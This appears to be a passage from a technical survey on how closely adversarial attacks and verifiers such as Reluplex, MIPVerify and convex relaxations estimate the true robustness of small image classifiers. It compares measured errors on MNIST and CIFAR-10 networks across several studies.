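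The attack alone would have given almost the same ratio. Its mean distance on the 35 pairs rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The verifier added proof that the gain was real. A defense that merely made the attack less effective could have raised the attack's distance to 0.18 while leaving the nearest adversarial example at 0.039, a gap of 78%. Carlini and colleagues found a gap on these pairs of 12% on the ordinary network and 11% on the adversarially trained one. They concluded that the training had not overfitted, meaning that it had not prepared the network for one kind of attack while leaving it vulnerable to others. Earlier work had shown that networks trained against a weak, single-step attack could still be vulnerable to stronger ones, and nobody knew whether the same would eventually prove true of networks trained against PGD.

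In seven of the 35 pairs, the nearest adversarial example with the target label was closer after adversarial training than before, by 12.8% on average. The distance for the other 28 must therefore have grown by more than the overall ratio. If the seven started at about the average distance, the nearest examples for the other 28 ended up roughly five times as far away as before training.

An image's minimal distortion depends only on the closest of its nine wrong labels, so these seven cases do not mean that a fifth of the images became less robust. Training could bring the closest "8" nearer to an image of a 5 and still leave the image more robust, if the closest "3" had been the nearest adversarial example and moved away. To determine whether an image became less robust, the verifier has to rule out closer examples for all nine labels, and the reported averages do not show how many images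 it did this for.

The seven could also be due to chance. Retraining a network changes its weights, so some distances would probably shrink even with ordinary training. Carlini and colleagues did not measure a second ordinary network, which would have shown how much variation to expect. A drop of 12.8% might fall within that variation, but a fourfold rise in the mean is much harder to explain by chance.

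The adversarially trained network was also much easier to verify. Under l∞, Reluplex finished 81 searches on it, against 38 on the ordinary network, and under l1 it finished 64 against 6. This happened even though searches on the adversarially trained network start from larger distances on average and so need more halving steps. Starting from the mean l∞ distances in the table, a search takes eight queries on the adversarially trained network and six on the ordinary one.

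Carlini and colleagues considered whether the adversarially trained network might be closer to linear, with fewer ReLUs switching on or off as the image changes. For each search, they counted the ReLUs whose state differed between the original image and the adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the two networks. The count may have missed the relevant difference because it compares only two points, while the verifier must account for every ReLU that could switch anywhere within the limit. They left the question open.

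### The proof and the sample

The first version of the study called its result the first proof, to the authors' knowledge, that a defense increases robustness. The revised version narrowed the claim to a defense not designed to be provable. By then, other researchers had presented certified defenses, which come with their own guarantee but worked only on small networks. Adversarial training can be applied to networks of any size but has no such guarantee, and Athalye and colleagues had just shown that defenses supported only by experiments often failed. Carlini and colleagues showed that a defense without a built-in guarantee could still pass a test whose result no later attack would overturn.

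Apart from possible rounding errors, the proof is as strong as claimed for the 35 pairs of image and target label. No future attack will find an adversarial example for any of them that is closer by more than the search's tolerance of 0.001. The revised version of the paper also claims that the training makes small networks in general more robust against all future attacks. This extrapolates from one pair of networks and ten images. Whether the result carries over to large networks is a separate question.

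Ten images are enough for some conclusions. However the images were chosen, one exact search can prove that a respected attack missed a much closer adversarial example, and another can prove that adversarial training moved one closer. Averages and frequencies, though, depend on the choice of images. Marro and Lombardi, who knew of no other study that tested attacks this way before their own much larger one, describe this study as covering 90 MNIST samples, but it covered ten images with nine targets each. The attack's failures clustered by image, so nine searches on one image provide less information than nine searches on different images would. If the attack failed badly on one image in ten, a random sample of ten would contain no such image about 35% of the time. The 35 pairs behind the comparison of the two networks may come from as few as four images.

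Carlini and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They took the seven worsened cases as a reason to evaluate defenses on a large set of images, but said it was still an open question how to choose a representative set. They also planned to publish their exact adversarial examples so that others could test new attacks against them.

Reluplex was too slow for a large set, but a faster verifier soon appeared. In November 2017, Tjeng and colleagues repeated the l1 searches with their MILP method on a network they had built to the same size and accuracy. They also used ten images, one of each digit, with nine targets per image. All 90 searches finished, whereas Reluplex had finished six on the ordinary network. The median search took about 19 minutes and the longest about 11 hours.

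The mean exact l1 distance was 7.74 on the rebuilt network. It was 7.49 on the original, using the distance to the closest adversarial example found for each of the 84 unfinished searches. The networks have different weights, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the attack was far from the optimum in most of the searches Reluplex could not finish.

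## Exact robust accuracy over the whole MNIST test set

On a network of 72 ReLUs, the MILP verifier's median search for a minimal l1 distortion took about 19 minutes, which is too slow for 10,000 images. Measuring robust accuracy takes less computation because it needs only one yes-or-no query per image, at a fixed ε. Tjeng and colleagues ran this query under the l∞ norm on every image in the MNIST test set and were the first to determine the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier. At ε = 0.1, their verifier proved that 9,562 of the 10,000 images were safe and the other 438 were not. The classifier misclassified 189 of those 438 even without a perturbation. Its exact robust accuracy is 95.62%, and its adversarial error is 4.38%.

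The network has 4,804 ReLUs in two convolutional layers, where each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and one fully connected layer of 100 units. The largest MNIST classifier that Tjeng and colleagues knew of in earlier studies had 200 units. Verifying the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors, roughly as long as training the network on one graphics card.

### Why the verifier could handle thousands of ReLUs

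A network with 4,804 ReLUs has up to 2⁴⁸⁰⁴ on/off patterns. The search is feasible because the verifier determines the state of most ReLUs before the search begins. Nearly every ReLU is on for some possible images and off for others, but when no pixel of a particular image can change by more than 0.1, most ReLUs stay in one state and the program needs no binary variable for them.

The verifier solves linear programs only for ReLUs that interval arithmetic cannot prove are always active or always inactive. It never solves them for the first layer, where interval arithmetic already gives the best possible bounds because each pixel can change independently of the others.

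Bounds on the logits can also rule out labels. For example, if the logit for "4" is at least 3 and the logit for "0" is at most 1, the predicted label can't be "0". If the bounds rule out every wrong label, the image is safe and no search is necessary.

How much these steps help depends on how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture at ε = 0.1. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had trained one with certified training, using a bound based on the triangle relaxation. Tjeng and colleagues trained the other themselves with PGD adversarial training. All the figures except those in the last row are averages per image.

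| | Certified training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable ReLUs | 121 | 546 |
| ReLUs proved always on | 1,553 | 3,383 |
| ReLUs proved always off | 3,130 | 875 |
| Labels ruled out | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| Time | 3.5 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Cases explored, 95th percentile | 0 | 3,529 |

The adversarially trained network has 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs and takes almost 40 times as long to verify on average. However, the time varies widely between images. Even for the adversarially trained network, the solver settled at least half the images without splitting on any ReLU. The solver spent most of its time on a minority of hard images, some of which needed tens of thousands of cases. About 300 images reached the 20-minute limit, and these alone add at least 36 seconds to the average.

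Tjeng and colleagues suggest that training for robustness makes ReLUs stable, because a network whose ReLUs seldom switch near an image responds less erratically to small changes. The certified network, which was trained for ε = 0.1, fits this explanation closely. When Tjeng and colleagues raised ε, the number of unstable ReLUs climbed sharply just past 0.102.

The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to verification time. A larger certified network with 48,064 ReLUs has only 312 unstable ones at ε = 0.1 and took 46 seconds per image, a third of the time taken by the adversarially trained network, which is a tenth of its size. The number of unstable ReLUs is a better guide but not a reliable one. A CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs had 1,906 unstable ones but took only 15 seconds per image. One likely reason is that it misclassifies 73% of the test images before any change, which makes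 those queries trivial. The bounds also ruled out an average of 6.9 of its ten labels.

### The measured errors

Tjeng and colleagues measured eleven combinations of network and ε, ten of which appear below. Each row gives the error on unaltered images, the error under PGD, the complete verifier's result, and the best upper bound that an incomplete verifier had previously proved. The complete verifier's result is exact when it is a single figure, and a range when the verifier ran out of time on some images.

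| Network and training | ε | Ordinary error | PGD error | Complete verifier | Earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Same architecture, certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| Same architecture, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| Same architecture, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
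| Same architecture, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | none |
| MNIST, two layers of 200, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 4.45% |
| Same architecture, certified | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 41.98% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 53.59% |
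| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% |

Each of the certified networks was trained for the ε in its row, so the rows for different limits describe different networks.

In the first row, PGD and the earlier certificate left 171 images undecided. The complete verifier found adversarial examples for 27 of them and proved the other 144 safe, so the certificate's bound was much further from the exact error than the attack's. In the fourth row, 2,327 images were undecided, of which 976 had adversarial examples and 1,351 were safe. Images the attack missed made up 42% of the undecided ones, compared with 16% in the first row. The fourth row's network is an extreme case, since it misclassifies a quarter of all unaltered digits, and at ε = 0.4 a person can often alter a digit enough to change its correct label.

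Both CIFAR-10 results are narrow ranges rather than exact values, because the verifier left 36 images unresolved at ε = 2/255 and 31 at ε = 8/255. For the smaller of the two networks, it reduced the uncertainty about the error from 5.4 percentage points to 0.4.

Even an inexact result can correct a comparison between networks. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, the earlier upper bounds on adversarial error were 35.03% for the small convolutional network and 41.98% for the large one. The small network looked more robust because it was easier to certify. Its exact error is 25.79%, while the large network's is at most 24.19%, so the large network is slightly more robust.

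For the small architecture at ε = 0.1, it is still unclear whether certified or adversarial training produces the more robust network. Under PGD, the two networks have almost identical errors, 4.11% and 4.10%. The exact error of the network with certified training is 4.38%, but that of the adversarially trained network is known only to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%, so the latter may be slightly more robust or much less so.

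### Which adversarial examples PGD missed

The complete verifier found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded, and for others that PGD had missed. Leaving out images that the network misclassifies without any change, which need no attack, PGD missed 11% of the vulnerable images on the small certified network for ε = 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4. PGD also missed 71 images, or 12%, on the adversarially trained network with two layers of 200 units.

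To find out which images PGD missed, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable test images for each of the four small certified networks by minimal distortion, in steps of 0.01. They ran PGD from one random starting point per image and counted how often it succeeded in each group. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimal distortion was small, but its success rate fell steeply as the minimal distortion approached ε.

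Tjeng and colleagues had expected this pattern. If the nearest adversarial example is well inside the limit, there are probably many others around it, and descent from many starting points will reach one of them. If it lies just inside the limit, the attack must find almost the worst possible change.

This also explains how an attack can come close to the minimum distortion on average and still miss many vulnerable images. Suppose an attack always finds an adversarial example 13% further away than the nearest one, which is about the average Carlini and colleagues measured for a different attack. At ε = 0.1, it will break every image whose minimal distortion is below 0.0885 and miss every image between 0.0885 and 0.1. If half of the vulnerable images fall in that narrow band, the attack misses half of them.

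The distance to the limit is only part of the explanation. Among images with the same minimal distortion, PGD did worse on networks trained for a larger ε, even when the distortion was far below either network's limit. By the reasoning above, an adversarial example at distance 0.05 should be easier to find within 0.4 than within 0.1. One possible reason for the opposite result is that PGD starts from a random point within the limit. At ε = 0.4, that point can be far from the original image, and descent from there may not reach the adversarial example.

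Tjeng and colleagues warned that the steep fall near ε could be exploited. Someone could train a network so that as many images as possible have their nearest adversarial example just inside ε. PGD would then miss many of these adversarial examples, and the network would look robust at ε without being so. Tjeng and colleagues did not train such a network, so how well this would work remains unknown.

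Something similar could happen without any intention to deceive. Training for robustness at ε rewards a network for moving adversarial examples past ε, but gives little reward for moving them further. Images for which training almost succeeds would then have minimal distortions just below ε, where PGD is weakest. A simple precaution is to run the attack at several values of ε. If the error under attack jumps when ε rises from 0.10 to 0.12, many images have adversarial examples at distances near 0.10, and the attack may have missed some that lie just below 0.10. A jump would show where an exact check is most useful, though it would not prove that the network is vulnerable at 0.10.

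### How much of the gap a stronger attack would close

Tjeng and colleagues called PGD a strong attack, but they did not report how many steps it took, and their analysis of the images it missed used a single random start. With more restarts, PGD would have found adversarial examples for some of those images, though probably for few of the ones where only a tiny share of starting points succeeds.

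Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give a better-documented comparison in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They trained their own MNIST networks with a later version of Wong and Kolter's method, then attacked every test image with 200 steps of PGD and ten random restarts. They also ran the MILP method of Tjeng and colleagues, with a limit of ten minutes per image, and counted an image as vulnerable if neither MILP nor a linear relaxation could determine whether it was. Their verified error is therefore an upper bound on the exact error, and the last column gives the largest share of vulnerable images that PGD can have missed. As before, the shares exclude images that the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered.

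| ε | Tjeng and colleagues: PGD / exact error | Share missed | Gowal and colleagues: PGD / verified error | Share missed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% / 4.38% | 11% | 2.89% / 3.01% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% / 10.68% | 18% | 6.93% / 7.27% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% / 25.79% | 21% | 26.16% / 26.92% | 6% |

The stronger attack missed at most about half the share that Tjeng and colleagues' attack missed at ε = 0.1 and 0.2, and less than a third of it at 0.3. The true shares may be smaller, because some of the gap between attack and verifier may come from images on which the verifier timed out. At ε = 0.3 the gap is 76 images, and 58 images timed out on the smallest network that Gowal and colleagues trained with this method. The networks differ from those that Tjeng and colleagues measured, so some of the improvement may come from the networks rather than the attack. Even so, much of the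 gap that Tjeng and colleagues found for ε up to 0.3 probably came from a weak attack.

For ε = 0.4, the evidence is less clear. Gowal and colleagues report a PGD error of 10.34% and a verified error of 14.88% for a network that they trained with bounds from interval arithmetic. If all 454 images between these two figures are vulnerable, PGD missed about a third of the vulnerable images. But interval arithmetic alone had already given an upper bound of 15.01%, so the slower verification proved only 13 more images safe. The 454 images could be a mixture of vulnerable images that PGD missed and images that the solver could not decide.

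An attack with ten restarts can also miss adversarial examples when the perturbation limit is small. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an 8 that the network still classified correctly after their full attack at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search found an allowed change that made the network classify it as a 2.

Changing the attack can find more adversarial examples than repeating it. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, introduced an attack that starts from an image the network already labels differently from the original. It then follows the boundary between the two labels towards the original image, using gradients to estimate the boundary's direction. One of their test cases was Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, apparently the one whose exact error at ε = 0.1 is 4.38%. After they tuned the settings of every attack, the network's accuracy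 on 1,000 images at ε = 0.15 was 76.5% under PGD, 72.5% under PGD with a different rule for choosing its steps, and 69.5% under the new attack.

Tuned PGD therefore overestimated this network's robust accuracy at ε = 0.15 by at least seven percentage points. The gap at ε = 0.1 was far smaller, at 0.27 points, but the two figures are not directly comparable. An ε of 0.15 is well above the value the network was trained for, and above the point where its number of unstable ReLUs rises sharply. With more ReLUs able to switch, the loss has more bends, which can make the gradient a poor guide for the attack. The exact error at 0.15 is not available, so it is unknown how much the new attack missed.

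PGD is weaker on some networks than on others. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 0.03, Brendel and colleagues reduced the accuracy measured with PGD from 57.1% to 57.0%. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 0.33, they reduced it from 60.1% to 49.1%. The size of PGD's error on one network is thus a poor guide to its error on another, even if both were trained with the same method.

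*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) searches the same kind of linear regions as GeoCert, without using gradients. The attack finds the smallest successful change within one region, then samples points near the best adversarial example so far to choose the next region. It checks only 400 or 500 regions, so it can miss the smallest change overall, but it works on networks with more than 2.5 million units. Under the l2 norm, it showed that PGD and other standard attacks overestimated the robustness of adversarially trained and certified networks, in some cases by a large margin.

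AutoAttack combines four different attacks, so it should close more of the gap than plain PGD, but it also misses some adversarial examples. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2022) looked for adversarial examples on images that existing attacks could not break and verifiers could not prove safe. Zhang said in a talk on the paper that these images had survived AutoAttack and 1,000 steps of PGD from 500 starting points.

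Their attack uses branch and bound, as complete verifiers do, but is designed to find an adversarial example quickly. It first takes the cases with the lowest bounds on the correct label's lead and fixes more ReLUs in them, until the remaining problem is small enough for a MILP solver. Meanwhile, a second search starts from inputs that fast attacks produced but that narrowly failed to fool the network. It keeps most ReLUs in the states they have at those inputs and lets the solver change the rest.

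Zhang and colleagues found adversarial examples that the other attacks had missed, and did so about ten times faster than a MILP solver given the whole problem. Like any attack, theirs can stop without an answer, because checking every case would usually take too long.

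## Seven attacks compared with the true optimum on 4,510 images

In a 2023 paper, Marro and Lombardi compared seven attacks with exact answers on many more images than the ten used in a 2017 comparison. They computed exact l∞ distances for 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, on nine networks per dataset, to find out whether an attack's errors are predictable. If an attack always returned a distance 10% too long, dividing by 1.1 would give the true distance, so the attack would be as useful as an exact search for many purposes.

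### The networks, the attacks and the solver

For each dataset, Marro and Lombardi designed three architectures with one or two hidden layers and between 1,922 and 79,510 weights. They trained each architecture in three ways: ordinary training, PGD adversarial training, and adversarial training with near-zero weights removed and an added loss that rewards stable ReLUs. It took them about four months to find networks that were reasonably accurate and that the solver could handle. Even so, the CIFAR-10 networks label only 32% to 56% of images correctly.

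Four of the seven attacks appeared above: PGD, the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the attack of Brendel and colleagues that follows the boundary between two labels. The basic iterative method is essentially PGD without the random start. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and moves the image to where the label would change if it were. The last attack adds random noise. PGD and some of the others work within a fixed limit, so Marro and Lombardi searched for the smallest limit at which each succeeded. They then pooled the attacks by keeping the closest adversarial example that any of the seven had found for each image.

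They ran the pool with two groups of settings. The "strong" settings, which they chose by hand over about three months, mostly allow thousands of steps, and the "balanced" settings mostly allow 100 or 200. MIPVerify, the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, then looked for the closest adversarial example, using the pool's distance to narrow the search. The main search could take up to two hours. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours, while the balanced attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer. The comparisons leave out 12% of the MNIST results and 16% of the CIFAR-10 results because the solver did not prove those answers optimal.

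Marro and Lombardi released the measurements as a dataset called UG100. According to *UG100 Dataset* (2022), it contains the adversarial examples and distances from every attack, along with the solver's bounds and running times. Anyone with a new attack can run it on the same images and networks and compare its distances with the optimum.

### How close the attacks came

The table shows how much further the adversarial examples found by the attacks with the strong settings were from the original images than the nearest adversarial examples were. Each figure is an average over nine networks.

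| Attack | Excess distance, MNIST | Excess distance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel and colleagues | 18.5% | 509% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Single step | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| All seven pooled | 4.09% | 2.21% |

The pool was much closer to the optimum than any single attack, because different attacks did well on different images. Its distance was within 1/255 of the exact distance for 80% of the MNIST results and 98% of the CIFAR-10 results. That threshold is lenient for CIFAR-10 because the networks are very fragile. On the CIFAR-10 network that Marro and Lombardi plot next to their main results, the exact distances reach only about 0.03, and 1/255 is about 0.004.

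The choice of attacks in the pool matters more than their number. On MNIST, the attack of Brendel and colleagues was only the fourth best on its own, but Marro and Lombardi found that removing it raised the pool's excess from 4.1% to 6.8%. Removing PGD raised it only to 4.3%, presumably because the basic iterative method finds nearly the same adversarial examples. Removing both the single-step method and random noise made no difference. With just three attacks (PGD, Carlini and Wagner's, and Brendel and colleagues'), the excess was 4.7%.

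More computation did not always help. Switching from the strong settings to the balanced ones, which use less computation, raised the excess slightly on MNIST, to 4.65%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10, to 2.04%. One reason is the attack of Brendel and colleagues, whose excess on CIFAR-10 was 509% with the strong settings and 51% with the balanced ones. The strong settings gave it 25 times as many steps but made each step a hundred times smaller, which probably left it stuck far from the original image.

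The strong pool's excess varied between networks, from 0.26% on one CIFAR-10 network to 8.76% on one MNIST network. For all six architectures, it was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Comparisons based on attacks alone would therefore make adversarial training look slightly better than it is. In the worst case, the excess was 4.5% on the ordinary network and 8.8% on the adversarially trained one, so the attacks would overstate the ratio of their mean distances by about 4%. That error is far too small to explain a fourfold gain like the one measured in 2017, but it could reverse the ranking of two nearly equal defenses.

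### Correcting an attack's distance

Calibrating an attack requires images with both a known attack distance and a known exact distance. A straight line fitted to these pairs converts an attack's distance into an estimate of the exact one, and the scatter around the line shows how reliable the estimate is. Marro and Lombardi measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the exact distance that the line accounts for. For the strong pool, the average R² was 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10.

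An inaccurate attack can still have a high R². On CIFAR-10, random noise gave distances about 13 times too long, yet its R² was 0.91 because the error was roughly proportional to the true distance. DeepFool alone had an R² of 0.989 there, higher than the 0.935 of a pool of three other attacks. Even an R² of 0.992 leaves a typical error of about 9% of the standard deviation of the distances, which can change whether an image is judged robust if its nearest adversarial example is at a distance close to ε.

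An invented example shows how a correction works. Suppose that in the calibration set the exact distance is typically 0.96 times the attack's distance, about what an excess of 4% implies, and is less than 0.85 times the attack's distance for only 1% of images. For a new image, the attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.110. The best estimate of the exact distance is 0.96 × 0.110 = 0.106, and a cautious estimate is 0.85 × 0.110 = 0.094. At ε = 0.1, the image counts as robust under the best estimate but not under the cautious one, which would require an attack distance above 0.118.

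Marro and Lombardi tested cautious corrections of this kind. They used quantile regression, which places a line so that a chosen share of the exact distances falls below it. A line set at 1% should overestimate the exact distance for only 1% of images. For each network, they fitted the line on four fifths of the images and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been tested. With the strong settings, the lines overestimated the distance for 0.9% to 1.2% of the test images, depending on the network.

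With the balanced settings, the share rose to 4.1% on one CIFAR-10 network and varied widely between the five tests. Surprisingly, the attacks were most accurate on this network, with an average excess of 0.18%. If large errors are rare, a calibration set may contain too few of them to show how large they can be.

Lines meant to lie above 99% of the exact distances were less reliable. On one MNIST network, the line lay above only 90% of them. This failure matters less because the attack's own distance is already a guaranteed upper bound.

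### Networks and inputs chosen to mislead the attack

All these tests fitted and checked the correction on the same network. They support a practical shortcut for a network that a solver can handle, which is to compute exact distances for some of the images, calibrate a fast attack on them, and use the attack for the rest. A network too large for any exact search needs a correction fitted on other networks, and Marro and Lombardi did not test whether such a correction would be accurate. The spread from 0.26% to 8.76% suggests that it would often be wrong by several percent, even among small networks with ordinary defenses. Marro and Lombardi also warn that their results may not hold for other data or other defended models.

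The error can be much larger if someone trains a network to mislead attacks. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this in *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers. For each chosen image, they picked a random change within ε and trained the network to give the changed image a wrong label. They aimed to give the wrong label only a small lead, because a large one made the adversarial example easier to find. At the same time, they used adversarial training to remove the adversarial examples that attacks could find, then discarded any planted example that a stronger attack found. This left 206 hidden adversarial examples in 26 networks. For each original image, the exact distance is at most ε, but the attacks find nothing within ε. A correction fitted to ordinary networks would shorten the attack's distance by a few percent, so the corrected distance could easily still exceed ε and wrongly suggest that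 the image is robust.

An adversary can also exploit rare errors on an ordinary network by choosing the input. Marro and Lombardi propose a defense, Counter-Attack, that runs an attack on every input the network receives and rejects the input if the attack can change its label within ε. If the attack is exact, the defense catches every adversarial example within ε. When x′ is an adversarial example made from x, x lies within ε of x′ and has a different label, so an exact search around x′ must find a label change. An ordinary attack gives no such guarantee because it may fail to find one. A correction that is right for 99% of test images helps less than that figure suggests, because the adversary can keep trying altered images until the correction fails on one.

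For some images, one can bound an attack's error without knowing any exact distances. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, follow the gradient from the image in a straight line until the label changes. If the image is close enough to the boundary between two labels, and the boundary does not bend too sharply, they can prove a limit on how far the resulting l2 distance exceeds the minimum. It is hard to know which images are close enough, because the radius within which the proof holds depends on the network's first and second derivatives. Brau and colleagues estimate this radius from experiments.

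### Scoring attacks without the true optimum

Benchmarks for large networks have to use a different reference, because nobody can compute the exact distances. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks (ImageNet is a collection of much larger photographs). For each image, they took the closest adversarial example that any of the attacks had found as the best known result. They then plotted robust accuracy against ε for each attack and scored the attack by

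score = (c·ε₀ − A) / (c·ε₀ − A*),

where c is the network's ordinary accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest limit at which the best known results break every image, A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the best known results. An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 100%, even if a much closer adversarial example exists that every attack missed.

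In UG100, PGD's distances on MNIST were 11.0% above the exact ones but only about 6.6% above those of the seven-attack pool, so a score measured against the pool would leave out roughly 40% of PGD's error. AttackBench's larger pool should bring its reference closer to the optimum, but many of the attacks in it are versions of the same few. In UG100, going from the best four attacks to all seven reduced the pool's excess over the exact distances on MNIST only from 4.36% to 4.09%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) calls the pooled result the "best-known lower bound on robustness", although the true robust accuracy may be lower.

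AttackBench shows that a calibration would have to be specific to one implementation. Under the l1 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% with code from another library. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the library's default of five random starting points instead of one. The extra starts used up the permitted number of network evaluations before the search reached smaller limits.

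*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a combination of attacks that works well on some networks also works well on others, a question Marro and Lombardi left open for their corrections. Scionis and colleagues chose combinations using 17 defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and tried them on 13 others. The average score, again relative to the best known results, differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups. On the 13 new networks, robust accuracy under the l2 norm was on average 1.5 points lower with their largest combination than with AutoAttack, and 4.8 points lower in one case. Under l∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, by 0.2 points on average. The choice of attacks therefore carried over well, but the distance to the true optimum is unknown for all 30 networks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that every attack in their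 pool relies on gradients, so their method does not faithfully evaluate defenses that hide or distort gradients.

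## Convex certificates compared with exact answers

Attacks overestimate robustness, while certificates from incomplete verifiers underestimate it. An image's certified radius is the largest ε at which the verifier proves the image safe. The ratio of this radius to the minimal distortion shows how loose the certificate is. Tjeng and colleagues compared the two on small, undefended MNIST networks, averaging over 100 test images. Under the l∞ norm, the best certified radius was less than half the minimal distortion, and the gap was wider on deeper networks.

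For a whole test set, a certificate's looseness is the share of safe images that it fails to prove safe. On the MNIST network whose exact error at ε = 0.1 is 4.38%, the earlier certificate missed 144 of the 9,562 safe images, or 1.5%. This share depends on ε as well as on the certificate. If every image had a minimal distortion of 0.1 and a certified radius of 0.05, the certificate would miss none of the safe images at ε = 0.04 and all of them at ε = 0.06.

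### The triangle relaxation and its error

For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, the triangle relaxation allows every output y from the true value up to the straight line that joins (l, 0) and (u, u):

max(z, 0) ≤ y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

This relaxation is the smallest convex set that contains every true pair of input and output (a set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points). The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to −ul/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1, that maximum is 0.5. Doubling both bounds doubles the error, and a stable ReLU has no error.

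*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example of how the triangle relaxation loosens the bound on a network's output. The network computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so its output never exceeds 1. The ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, so the relaxation allows the ReLU's output to be as high as (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. When both inputs are 1, the real ReLU outputs 0, but the relaxed one can output 0.5, which raises the upper bound on the network's output to 1.5.

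The error grows when later layers use this result. To include a third input, the network can compute the larger of x₃ and the previous result m as x₃ + ReLU(m − x₃). The true m is at most 1, but the verifier's upper bound on it is 1.5, so the verifier takes the new ReLU's input to range from −1 to 1.5. With m = 1.5 and x₃ = 1, the triangle allows the ReLU to output 0.9, which raises the bound to 1.9. A fourth input raises it to 2.24, although the true maximum is still 1. The bound loosens at each step because the earlier error adds directly to the later values and also widens the later triangles.

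### The best possible triangle bound

By 2019, researchers had published many fast verifiers that relax each ReLU separately but differ in algorithm and looseness. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) investigated whether a better algorithm of this kind could come close to the exact answer. They showed that the existing methods fit into one framework and that none can give a better bound than the linear program in which every ReLU has its own triangle. Some verifiers work on that program and others on its dual, a companion problem in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound. They proved that the best achievable bound is the same in both cases.

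They then computed the limit. For each image, they went through the network layer by layer, solving linear programs to find the tightest bounds on every ReLU's input, and then solved one more for each wrong label. A network with 10,000 ReLUs needs roughly 10,000 linear programs per image. The study needed about 100 million, which took more than 22 years of processor time spread over 1,000 machines.

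Salman and colleagues compared this best triangle bound on the MNIST test set with the fast bound of Wong and Kolter and with the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which they ran with a limit of one hour per image. The table shows the adversarial errors. The last column is calculated from the others and shows a range wherever MILP timed out on some images.

| Hidden layers and training | ε | MILP result | Best triangle bound | Wong and Kolter's bound | Safe images the best triangle bound misses |
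|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 100, ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% | 15–18% |
| Same network | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% | 33–57% |
| Same network | 0.05 | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% | 66–96% |
| Two of 100, adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% | 5–6% |
| Same architecture, adversarial | 0.05 | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% | 13–18% |
| Same architecture, adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% | 41–54% |
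| Same architecture, certified | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% | 3% |
| Same architecture, certified | 0.2 | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% | 2% |
| Same architecture, certified | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% | 1% |
| Same architecture, certified | 0.4 | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% | 3% |
| One of 500, semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% | 42–53% |

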